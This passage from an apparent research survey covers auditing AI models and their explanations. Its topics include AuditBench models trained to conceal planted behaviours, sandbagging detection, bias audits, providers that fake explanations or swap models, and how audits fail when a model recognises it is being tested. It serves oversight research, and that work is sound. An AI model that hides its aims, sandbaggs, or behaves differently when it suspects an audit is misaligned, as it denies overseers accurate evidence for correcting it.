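1. The best predictor picks the more likely answer. If "yes" has probability p, the predictor is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|.
2. Learning W changes p to some other value, q. The gain in accuracy is therefore at most the average of |q − p|.
3. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that |q − p| is at most √(½ KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old predictions.
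4. The average of this divergence is the mutual information, and an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average.

Suppose the chance of a loan refusal, given the record, is 50%, and an internal tool moves it to 60% or 40%, equally often. The best predictor's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The tool supplies 0.020 nats, so the formula allows a gain of up to √0.010, or 0.10, almost exactly the real gain. Now suppose the chance given the record is 80%, and the tool moves it to 90% or 70%. The best guess is a refusal in both cases, so the tool doesn't improve accuracy, although the formula would allow a gain of up to 0.13.

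If the text already determines the answer, the mutual information is zero and no internal tool can improve the prediction. Experimenters therefore have to control what the model's explanations reveal before they attribute a discovery to an internal tool.

Real auditors can do worse when they receive more information, unlike the ideal predictor in the formula, which can ignore whatever is useless. In *Pando*, circuit tracing, which maps the influences between internal features, produced up to 200,000 tokens of output. It lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 70.7% on the models with true explanations.

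The limit also applies only to predicting answers. In the earlier example of two loan models that always make the same decisions, a full record of inputs and answers predicts every decision, so the formula gives internal access a value of zero. But only internal access can show whether the value M causes the refusals. *Pando* therefore measures how much internal access helps with behavioural claims, but provides little evidence about how much it helps with mechanistic ones.

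### Searching for an unknown behaviour

The auditors in *Pando* knew which decision they had to explain, but auditors often don't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. To test auditing under these harder conditions, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to disclose it.

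The auditor was a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent. It could always chat with the model and set the model's general instructions, and in most configurations it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and succeeded if another model judged that any of them matched the hidden behaviour. Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, so the success rates are useful mainly for comparing tools.

| Tool | What it requires | Success rate |
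|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | Ordinary chat access | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model | Control of the prompt format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Control of the prompt format | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Control of the start of the reply | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Writing activations | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool and collected the results. Without the helper, the same three methods scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat. The agent often failed to use the tools it had. For example, it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

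The best tool used no activations or weights, and *AuditBench* classes it as black-box, but many API customers could not use it. A chat API puts each message into a fixed format that marks whose turn it is. Text completion requires leaving out this format, and making the model write the user's message requires ending the prompt with the marker that opens the user's turn. Public chat APIs may allow neither, and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 also reject prefilling. For a customer with only a chat API, the relevant success rate is 35.5%. A helper model that wrote ordinary chat messages might raise this rate, but the most similar tool in the study did not. The agent succeeded in 30.9% of runs when it could read transcripts from Petri, a program that automatically holds many test conversations. Most of Petri's default scenarios were about sabotage, which had little to do with the planted behaviours.

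Results also varied widely between models around the 58.0% average. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Since all four groups were the same size, the models trained on conversations must have averaged only about 31%. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar documents when it completes raw text. On the hardest group, which combined example conversations with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

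Internal tools helped on only some models. On the document-trained models with weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference on the matching conversation-trained models, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with stronger training against confession. Steering towards honesty lowered success the most, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

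A tool can suggest what an auditing agent should ask about. In one group of models, an agent using only chat identified the hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because the tool showed features related to AI governance and the agent then asked about AI policy. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded in 14. Text completion and prefilling, both with a helper model, reached 15.

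None of the internal tools helped the agent find the behaviour of praising only Anthropic researchers. But when the agent made the model write users' messages, the imaginary users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. In both cases, the agent used the tool's output to decide what to test, then confirmed the behaviour through ordinary chat.

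*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a better result for internal access. The oracle matched or beat the best text-only methods on two of three tasks where a model had to keep a secret. The strongest text-only method across the three tasks made the model finish a user's message that began with words like "The secret is", so it needed control of the prompt format.

### Telling a hidden ability from a missing one

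A model that fails a test may be unable to do the task, or it may be sandbagging (hiding its ability). *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tried to tell the difference. The detecting team had three or four members and received five models, two of which were sandbagging.

In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the activations to look for deception, but it was not allowed to train the models or use gradients. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly suspecting all three that were not sandbagging. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct examples of a task. It then classified two of the five correctly.

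Random guessing would get 2.5 of the five models right on average, and with so few models neither score is clearly different from that. The game also doesn't measure the value of activations very well, because access to them is only useful if the auditor has good reason to trust the tools, and the team didn't trust its probes. It therefore relied mainly on transcripts and prompts, although Taylor and colleagues found that the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions.

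Training on one correct example exposed the sandbagging model that the team had missed. But training can also improve a model that wasn't hiding anything, so a higher score doesn't prove sandbagging. In principle, a customer could run this test through a fine-tuning API without seeing any activations, so OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning is a loss for outside evaluators.

### Biases that appear in the reasoning

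Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, studied something closer to the loan example. They audited 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained to answer medical questions with a bias about the patient's race, sex or age. They trained the models only on which answer to choose, not on how to explain it. When they later asked for step-by-step reasoning, its style came from the original model. They then measured how often the reasoning behind a biased answer openly used the patient's trait:

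| Bias | Models | Biased answers with the trait in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lower doses for Asian patients | 61 | 79% |
| Diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis | 59 | 44% |
| Aggressive treatment for young patients | 43 | 9% |

An auditing agent saw ten of a model's answers, asked its own questions and described any bias it found. Another model scored the description from 1 to 5. Without internal tools, audits did best on race and worst on age. The rank correlation between the audit score and how often the reasoning used the trait was 0.79, where 1 would mean both ranked the models identically. Other differences between the three biases could explain much of this correlation, but it is consistent with the text-only auditor usually finding the bias when the model wrote it down.

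The auditor used on average only 3.4 of its 15 turns in the text-only audits, so it could have tried harder. An auditor could also change the patient's age in many questions and count the answers, as Matton and colleagues did with other concepts. This method does not require the reasoning to mention age.

Internal tools did not make up for reasoning that failed to mention a bias. All three tools that Wang and colleagues tried helped with race, which was already the easiest bias to find. Steering towards honesty lowered the score on age by 0.21. In one case, the steered model mentioned lithium, a drug that was not in the question. The agent spent the rest of one audit on an imaginary bias towards lithium, and it did not test the effect of age in any of its audits.

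In one successful case, the auditor used a tool that estimates which words an internal state makes more likely. The tool displayed "Asians" and "ethnicity" alongside "dosage" and "minimal", which helped the auditor recognise that the model was giving Asian patients too little medicine. Without the tool, the auditor had noticed only that some answers were clinically unsound. The model's reasoning had mentioned that the patient was from Asia, so the tool mainly drew attention to something already in the text.

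### When the test models are damaged

Training a model to have one behaviour can damage its other abilities, making it a poor stand-in for a real model. Wang and colleagues checked 80 of the car-buying models from *Pando*, all trained to give only an answer. The quality of their general conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and a score for how closely their reasoning resembled the original's had fallen to 46.7%. When asked to continue after "because", one of the models wrote nothing, while a version that Wang and colleagues had retrained with a gentler method gave a reason. *Pando* may therefore understate what an auditor could learn by asking an undamaged model.

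The damage may also have affected the internal tools. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models with the same rules and repeated the audits. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Together, four measures of a model's condition explained an extra 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens improved. Wang and colleagues found no comparably robust link for the other tools, including relevance patching. These results cast some doubt on *Pando*'s finding that the logit lens is useless, but much less on its finding that gradients help.

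These correlations should be read with caution. Wang and colleagues found that the models with better general abilities among the original 80 were also easier to audit from the ten answers alone. The auditor in that test never interacted with the model, so the model's abilities could not have helped. Some rules were probably simpler than they looked, which made them easier to learn without damage and also easier to guess. For half of the 20 two-field rules, a one-field rule gave the same answers on all 100 test inputs. Comparing each model with its retrained version avoids this problem, because the rule stays the same.

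Damage biases comparisons in different directions, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct the published results. Among the clinical models with the race bias, internal readings contained more clues in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but among those with the sex bias, they contained fewer clues in models that had kept more of their conversational ability.

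### Why the results differ

The studies look contradictory partly because "internal access" covers such different tools. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders added little in both *Pando* and *AuditBench*. The methods that helped consistently in *Pando* used gradients to trace a particular answer back to its inputs. *AuditBench* did not test any method of that kind, and doing so would have been hard because gradients are computed from a specific output. An auditor looking for anything suspicious first has to find such an output, whereas a regulator asking about a loan refusal already has one.

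The text-only results differ mainly because the models' text revealed different amounts about the hidden behaviour. True explanations, reasoning that mentions a patient's race and documents that describe a hidden behaviour all state the answer. Internal tools add little in these cases, as Zhong and colleagues' formula predicts. When the text doesn't reveal the answer, internal information can help more, but the auditor still needs a tool that identifies what affects the output. The age bias shows that the available tools can fail to find a cause that the text doesn't reveal.

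Most failures in these studies occurred because the auditors didn't think of the right question. Once an auditor suspects that a model favours Anthropic researchers or undertreats Asian patients, they can test the suspicion through an ordinary API by making a controlled change to the input. Internal access and unusual prompt formats are most valuable when the auditor is still searching for the behaviour and doesn't know what to change.

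### How far the results carry to frontier models

The largest model in the *Pando*, *AuditBench* and clinical audits had 70 billion parameters, and researchers had planted each behaviour through training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small part of the model in ways that tools can often read. A behaviour that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out and harder to find. Frontier models may also recognise an audit and behave differently during it, which would hurt text-only methods most.

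Zhong and colleagues argue that the failures are still informative, because tools that struggle with small models and simple rules are unlikely to solve harder problems. This is reasonable if the tools failed because the task was hard, but the damage to the models weakens the argument. If a tool failed because training had disrupted a model's internal states, it might work better on an undamaged frontier model.

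The auditors in these studies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, are well behind today's best models, and many of the failures in *AuditBench* happened because the agent ignored a useful tool or misunderstood its output. A stronger auditor would probably do better with every kind of access. It might gain most from internal tools, whose output is harder to interpret, but these studies don't test that.

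*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real practice, because it tests the audit that Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, without wrongly flagging either of the two others. The researchers conclude that the audit would probably catch a Claude model of that time if it were openly trying to sabotage the company. They had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage, so the result doesn't extend to a model that hides its aims.

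The chat-only success rate in *AuditBench*, 35.5%, gives a rough idea of how little a clean audit should reassure an evaluator. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses an audit with that success rate and no false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 6.7%. With a success rate of 58.0%, it would fall to 4.5%. Real audits do raise false alarms, but *AuditBench* has no data on how often, because all 56 of its models had hidden behaviours.

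## Checking explanations when the provider is not trusted

The methods described so far assume that each reply comes from the model under study. If the provider sends false replies instead, even a flawless audit is unreliable. A bank that illegally refuses applicants because of their postcode has a good reason to send false replies, and it can, because it controls the computers that return both the decision and the explanation.

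### Why one explanation proves nothing

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such a service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour but gives a more acceptable reason, such as their white shoes. Someone turned away can confirm that they are wearing white shoes, but can't tell from their own refusal whether the bouncer refuses everyone who wears them.

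An online service can automate this lie:

1. It makes the decision with its real rule, which uses the postcode.
2. It constructs a harmless rule that ignores the postcode but gives the same decision for this applicant.
3. It explains the harmless rule and sends that explanation to the applicant.

The second step always succeeds because every rule that ignores the postcode has an opposite that also ignores it but reverses every decision. One of the two refuses this applicant and the other approves them, so exactly half of these harmless rules agree with any single decision.

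Many of these rules would sound absurd, but Le Merrer and Trédan show that sensible ones can be easy to find. If the real rule is a decision tree, the service can delete each test of a forbidden feature and keep the branch that the applicant would have taken. Suppose a bank refuses people who earn under £30,000 and live in certain postcodes, and approves everyone else. If an applicant from one of those postcodes earns £25,000, the bank can delete the postcode test and give the rule as "refuse anyone who earns under £30,000", which fits the applicant's refusal but hides the role of the postcode.

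### Catching the lie with matched pairs

An evaluator can expose the lie by finding someone from another postcode who also earns £25,000, matches the first applicant in every other permitted respect, and gets the loan. No rule that ignores postcodes can produce both decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such applications an incoherent pair, and prove that one exists whenever a forbidden feature affects any decision. A single pair proves that the service uses a forbidden feature, as long as the service always gives the same answer to the same input. A language model may give different answers, so the evaluator has to run both applications repeatedly. Failing to find a pair doesn't rule out the use of a forbidden feature unless the evaluator has tried every possible input.

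To see how hard these pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers. They treated four features as forbidden. For each of 50 customers the networks had not seen in training, they replaced the forbidden features with those of each of the other 49.

| Feature replaced | Share of replacements that changed the decision | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding one |
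|---|---|---|
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |
| Foreigner status | 2.27% | 201 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 1,704 |

The last column follows from the second if the pairs are independent. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher numbers, from 160 to 2,555, but for a 99.9% chance. When they instead set one forbidden feature to a random value, 8.09% of the changes reversed the decision. However, a service might notice such artificial customers.

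These rates probably understate what a careful auditor could achieve. Two customers often have the same sex or foreigner status, so many of the replacements must have changed nothing. The rates also depend on how much the service discriminates. Suppose a bank approves 50% of applicants with one kind of surname and 40% of otherwise identical applicants with another, and never favours the second group. Swapping the surname then changes the decision in 10% of cases, and testing 44 pairs gives a 99% chance of finding such a case. If the approval rates are 50% and 49%, the auditor needs 459 pairs for the same chance. A bank can make this test harder by limiting how many applications each person may submit.

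These tests are the same surname swaps that a regulator could have run without the bank's explanation. An explanation makes a lie easier to catch only if it commits the bank to a general rule. For example, "we refuse anyone who earns under £30,000" is false if even one person on £25,000 gets a loan, whatever else is on their form. A cautious bank would therefore give a narrower reason, such as "we refuse people with your income, your debts and your time in your job", which applies to hardly anyone else.

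### The cost of checking narrow explanations

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how much data an auditor needs to check explanations of this kind. They define a local explanation as a region around one input and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model within that region. The methods LIME and Anchors roughly fit this definition, but SHAP does not. An explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share, γ, of the cases in its region. The auditor wants to know what fraction of the explanations are bad.

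This auditor can't choose the inputs and instead receives a random sample of applicants, each with a decision and an explanation. To check an explanation, the auditor needs other applicants who fall within its region. If the smallest region covers a share λ of all applicants, the auditor must sample about 1/λ applicants on average to find one in it. If a region covers one applicant in 10,000, a campaign group with 5,000 refusal letters would probably have no second case to compare.

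A clever auditor might hope to combine weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this doesn't help enough. For any auditing method, there is some model and some set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the sample is no larger than

n = c / (ε λ^(1 − kε))

Here ε is the larger of the two errors that the auditor is willing to tolerate (in the cutoff γ and in the final estimate), and c and k are constants. When ε is small, the required sample grows roughly as 1/λ. They also give a method that works with a sample of about

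1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

apart from constants and logarithms, where ε₁ is the tolerated relative error in γ and ε₂ the tolerated error in the estimated fraction. The method splits the applicants into two groups and uses one to check the explanations given to the other. It also needs a sample that grows as 1/λ, so the lower bound can't be improved much. With λ = 1/10,000 and both γ and ε₁ at 0.1, the second term is 100 million.

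Honest explanations can have tiny regions too. In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's example, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions. The model gives one answer on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite answer on the middle one. The explanation for a point on the outer sphere must be a linear rule that applies within a ball around that point. Because the spheres curve, the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball if the ball contains more than 3^(1−d) of all the data. In 20 dimensions, that fraction is less than one in a billion.

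They built this example to make the point, and a typical loan model with 20 inputs may be much easier to explain. Free text may be harder, because an explanation based on altered copies of one 200-word application covers a region that no other real applicant is likely to fall into. Even a good result in such an audit would not show that the provider is trustworthy. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say explanations can closely match the model's decisions and still mislead in other ways.

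### An auditor who chooses the inputs

A regulator with API access doesn't have to wait for suitable applicants, because it can write applications that fall within the region. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, use a standard inequality to show how many an auditor needs. If n applications drawn at random from the region agree with the stated rule at a rate of τ̂, and the true rate is τ, then

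Pr(|τ̂ − τ| ≥ Δ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Δ²n)

The auditor needs 738 applications to be 95% sure of being within five percentage points. The formula includes neither λ nor the number of features, so choosing the inputs avoids the 1/λ bound on queries.

The auditor still has to know where the region is. An anchor's region is defined by a set of conditions, but LIME's is normally vague. The test applications should also resemble real ones, and finding realistic examples in a rare region may mean searching about 1/λ records for each one. That search uses no API calls, though it may require data the auditor doesn't have. In the three-sphere example, an auditor could quickly confirm an accurate explanation, but it would cover less than a billionth of the data.

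Yadav and colleagues also asked whether honest explanations let an auditor use fewer queries to find out if a feature such as postcode affects any decisions. Without explanations, the auditor changes the postcode in random applications and compares the decisions. If the change alters the decision in at least 1% of cases, testing 299 pairs of original and altered applications gives a 95% chance of finding at least one where the decisions differ.

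A single query is enough to find the relative weights of a model's features if the model is simple enough and the provider gives the right kind of explanation. A linear model, for example, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and refuses applicants whose total is below a cutoff. A counterfactual explanation gives the most similar application that would have received the opposite decision. The smallest change that reaches the cutoff alters each feature in proportion to its weight, so if income has three times the weight of postcode, the counterfactual changes income three times as much. If it doesn't change the postcode, the postcode's weight is zero.

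Anchors are less useful. In the worst case they save nothing over learning the linear model from its decisions alone, although in experiments on the Adult income dataset, typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path that each input took through the tree as the explanation. They compared this with random pairs on three datasets:

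| Dataset, with the deepest tree tested | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

These savings depend on knowing what type of model the provider uses, and a language model is neither linear nor a decision tree. The savings also depend on the provider's honesty. A bank could defeat the one-query test by returning a false counterfactual in which the postcode stays the same. The auditor could look for a closer application with the opposite decision, but Yadav and colleagues warn that proving none exists can be computationally hard.

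Checking an anchor to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 queries by the formula above, while testing the 299 random pairs takes about 600. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring the explanations when the provider is likely to lie. This is good advice for the regulator, who wants to know whether the postcode matters and doesn't need to prove that the bank's stated reason is false.

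Even random pairs fail if the provider uses a completely different model to answer the auditor. Yadav and colleagues say that no auditor could detect this from the answers. They suggest that the provider give the model to a trusted third party, which would answer the auditor's queries.

### Whether the tested model is the deployed one

Substitution is easier to detect when the auditor has a reference to compare the service with. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare text from an API with text from a trusted copy of the model. They sample completions of the same prompts from both and count how many positions match in each pair of completions. If both sources run the same model, completions should match about as often across sources as within one source. They use simulation or shuffle the samples to judge whether a difference could be due to chance, much as Rauba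 and colleagues did.

With 25 prompts and about ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. It was much weaker against the mildest kind of quantization. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Some differed as much as a different model would have, but the test can't show why.

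Outsiders can test a reseller of a closed model by comparing it with the developer's own API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers, and audited three of them in depth. Of the 24 endpoints they tested, 11 failed a check of whether their text resembled the advertised model's. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. They caution that passing the resemblance check is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and doesn't guarantee that the same model will answer later. Researchers who study explanations through a reseller may therefore be explaining the wrong model.

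Newer tests are cheaper. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, so the pattern of choices over 50 repetitions of each of five questions works as a fingerprint. The researchers compare the suspect service's pattern with one collected in advance from a trusted source. They tried every combination of claimed and actual model among 16 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four claimed models examined in more detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

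The test also flags the right model when its settings or instructions have changed. After larger changes, such as giving the model a persona, the test flagged the genuine GPT-6 Sol every time. An auditor of explanations should want to know about such changes, because new instructions can change the reasons for a loan decision as much as a new model can. Someone checking whether they are getting the model they paid for would call these false alarms.

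A dishonest provider can make substitution harder to detect by swapping the model for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that Gao's test did no better than chance when a service sent only 20% of requests to a quantized model. Mixing shrinks the difference that a test has to detect. If the real model refuses 50% of applicants and the substitute refuses 60%, it takes about 384 runs of each to tell them apart. A service that uses the substitute for a fifth of requests refuses 52% overall, and telling that from 50% takes roughly 25 times as many runs.

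A service can also recognise audit queries and send them to the genuine model. Fixed benchmark questions are easy to recognise, and so would be 50 identical requests to pick a colour. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A regulator could make its test applications harder to recognise by sending them through the same channel as ordinary customers, spread over time and under different names.

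Log-probabilities would help where the API returns them, but Cai and colleagues point out that checking them requires a trusted copy of the model. When the developer of a closed model is suspected of cheating, outsiders have neither a trusted copy nor an independent API. They can compare the service's answers with its earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but this detects only changes, so it would miss a developer who has shown auditors a different model from the beginning.

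### Cryptographic proofs of explanations

A provider could settle some of these doubts without publishing its model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines two cryptographic tools to do this. The first is a commitment, a short string that the provider computes from the model's weights and publishes in advance. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and the provider can't later find different weights that match it. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the provider prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data.

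When a customer applies for a loan, the bank returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that covers each step of LIME. The bank and the customer each contribute a random number to generate LIME's altered copies of the application, so the bank can't pick copies that make its model look good. The proof shows that the answers on those copies came from the committed model. It also shows that the bank's solution for LIME's linear formula is close to the best possible one, because checking this is faster than fitting the formula again inside the proof.

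This blocks the bouncer's trick, because the bank can no longer invent a new harmless rule for each applicant. The decision and the explanation must come from the same model, and every customer can check that it is the one the bank committed to.

In the experiments, proofs for standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and each was at most 13 kilobytes. A variant that first searches for the nearest point where the decision changes took 4.85 minutes. These times are practical for a loan application, but the models were tiny. The neural networks each had 14 to 23 inputs, two layers of 16 units, and fewer than a thousand weights. The other models were forests of five or six decision trees.

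Language models have billions of weights, and LIME needs an answer for every altered copy of the input. *ExpProof* used 300 copies. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Kang and colleagues in which proving one prediction by a small image classifier took 41 minutes. At that speed, 300 predictions would take more than eight days. Proof systems have improved since then, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large language models as substantial.

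A valid proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME's explanation is faithful. LIME can be wrong even about a model that wasn't designed to mislead it. The bank could also commit to a model that it had trained to mislead LIME. Such a model might use the postcode on real applications but ignore it on inputs that look like LIME's altered copies. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues say that preventing this would require a further proof about how the bank trained the model.

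For language models, special hardware is a more realistic way to prove a model's identity. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed area that the operator can't tamper with, and let users verify which model is running. Cai and colleagues tested this on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The protection slowed text generation by about 15% with a single request and by less than 3% with 64 requests at once. The provider has to adopt the hardware and let outsiders verify the software and weights, and users have to trust the chipmaker. In principle, the same chip could also run the explanation method, which would extend much of *ExpProof*'s guarantee to models far too large for its proofs.

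## What outside evaluators can certify and what access they get

Even when sealed hardware proves which model gave an answer, the evaluator still has to decide what to write in the audit report. Here are four statements that an evaluator might want to sign about the bank's loan model:

| Statement | Access it requires | Caveat it must carry |
|---|---|---|
| "In 400 runs of one application under each of two surnames, the model refused 60% under one and 50% under the other." | Output only | The result covers one application, one version of the model and its settings on those dates. It assumes that the bank uses the same model for customers. |
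| "A note saying that a colleague expected a refusal changed the decision, and the model's reasoning did not mention the note." | Output only for the note's effect; the raw chain of thought for the omission | If the evaluator saw only a summary or a final explanation, the statement must say so. |
| "In 50 low-income applications, replacing one internal value with its high-income value reversed the refusal." | Writing activations | Other mechanisms could produce the same result, and other applications may behave differently. |
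| "The model does not pursue a hidden aim." | No kind of access is enough | The evaluator should describe the search and its success rate on known cases instead. |

The surname statement should also give its margin of error. With 400 runs of each version, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference is about 3 to 17 points. To say that the model disadvantages a whole group of people, the evaluator would need many applications and several surnames from each group, because any one surname may have unusual associations.

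The problem with the last statement is partly statistical. Suppose an evaluator watches 3,000 runs and never sees the model mislead the bank. If the model misleads the bank at a rate r, the chance of seeing no cases in 3,000 runs is (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.001. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 on applications like those tested. A bank that handles a million applications a year could still have nearly 1,000 cases annually.

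Evaluation awareness raises this limit. If the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one in a share s of the runs, only 3,000(1 − s) runs are informative and the limit becomes about 0.001/(1 − s). That is 1 in 100 when s is 0.9, and the runs set no limit when s is 1. An outsider who can't see the raw reasoning or the activations has little basis for estimating s.

"Pursue" also implies more than "do", because it suggests that something inside the model is directed at an end. A model may have such an aim without yet having had an opportunity to act on it. An evaluator could instead write: "We searched for hidden aims with methods that detected 11 of 20 aims planted in test models. We found none in this model." This is less reassuring, but it helps readers judge how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

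### How much access evaluators should have

In their 2024 paper classifying kinds of access, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that output-only access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. With white-box access, auditors can mount stronger attacks on a model, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. The researchers also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about the training methods, the data, the deployment and the developer's own test results. They say every audit should disclose its access and methods, because audits with different access can differ so much.

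In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) consider how to run audits in practice and conclude that auditors should get at least black-box access, because it balances trade secrets, data privacy, standardisation and efficiency. For example, a regulator can send the same applications to ten banks without knowing how their models work, and without the banks handing over model weights or customer data. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it, as a court does. They use this framework to decide when an auditor needs further access.

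The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the access an auditor needs depends on what they have to certify. If the law defines discrimination by the decisions people receive, an auditor can test for it directly by swapping surnames, and seeing the model's activations would add little. If the question is whether a model has a hidden aim, an auditor who presumes it has none can run every black-box test and find no evidence to the contrary simply because the tests are weak.

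*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), separates access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed. The time ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper then combines model access and information into three access levels (AL):

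| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers, since evaluators with more time and context can rerun a surprising test before reporting it. But they designed the levels to test what a model can do, not to explain why it does it. "Grey-box" is a broad term, so an AL2 evaluator might be unable to read an internal value, let alone replace one as the third statement requires. A contract for auditing explanations would do better to list the permitted operations, such as "read and overwrite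 activations at any layer".

Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) made such a list in May 2026, for evaluations of whether people could lose control of an AI system. They want evaluators to have at least these kinds of access:

- the raw chain of thought
- intermediate activations
- fine-tuning
- versions of the model with fewer safeguards

They also ask for steerable endpoints, which are APIs that let an evaluator reduce the model's awareness that it is being evaluated. They argue for access to activations mainly because safety training may stop a model from expressing a harmful aim without removing the aim's internal representation. They expect that representation to be harder to hide through training than the text is to change.

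Apollo Research says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. That is a sensible precaution when a test finds nothing, but it is too strong when swapping surnames changes the model's decisions. If the model refuses more people with one surname even when evaluation awareness is present, it treats the surnames differently, although the gap may be larger or smaller with real applicants.

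The two organisations also propose parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what a developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. The burden of argument falls on the developer, which has already built the tools. A developer that does little internal testing would owe outsiders very little under this rule, so parity also needs a minimum standard. If both teams use the same tools, a fault such as a flawed steering direction would mislead both, though outsiders who can read activations can at least construct their own direction. Apollo Research tests models for the leading developers, so it would benefit from the access it recommends, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

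### Theft, trade secrets and secure access

Developers have several reasons to hesitate to give evaluators deeper access, including the risk of leaks through log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can fine-tune the model and inspect its safety filters learns how to get past them, and that a malicious one could carry out a cyberattack using a version of the model without refusals. Evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes time from staff who may have no experience doing it.

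Access given to an honest evaluator can still be stolen. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. The stolen key worked only for public models, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. The theft would have been much worse if the key had given access to an unreleased model without safeguards.

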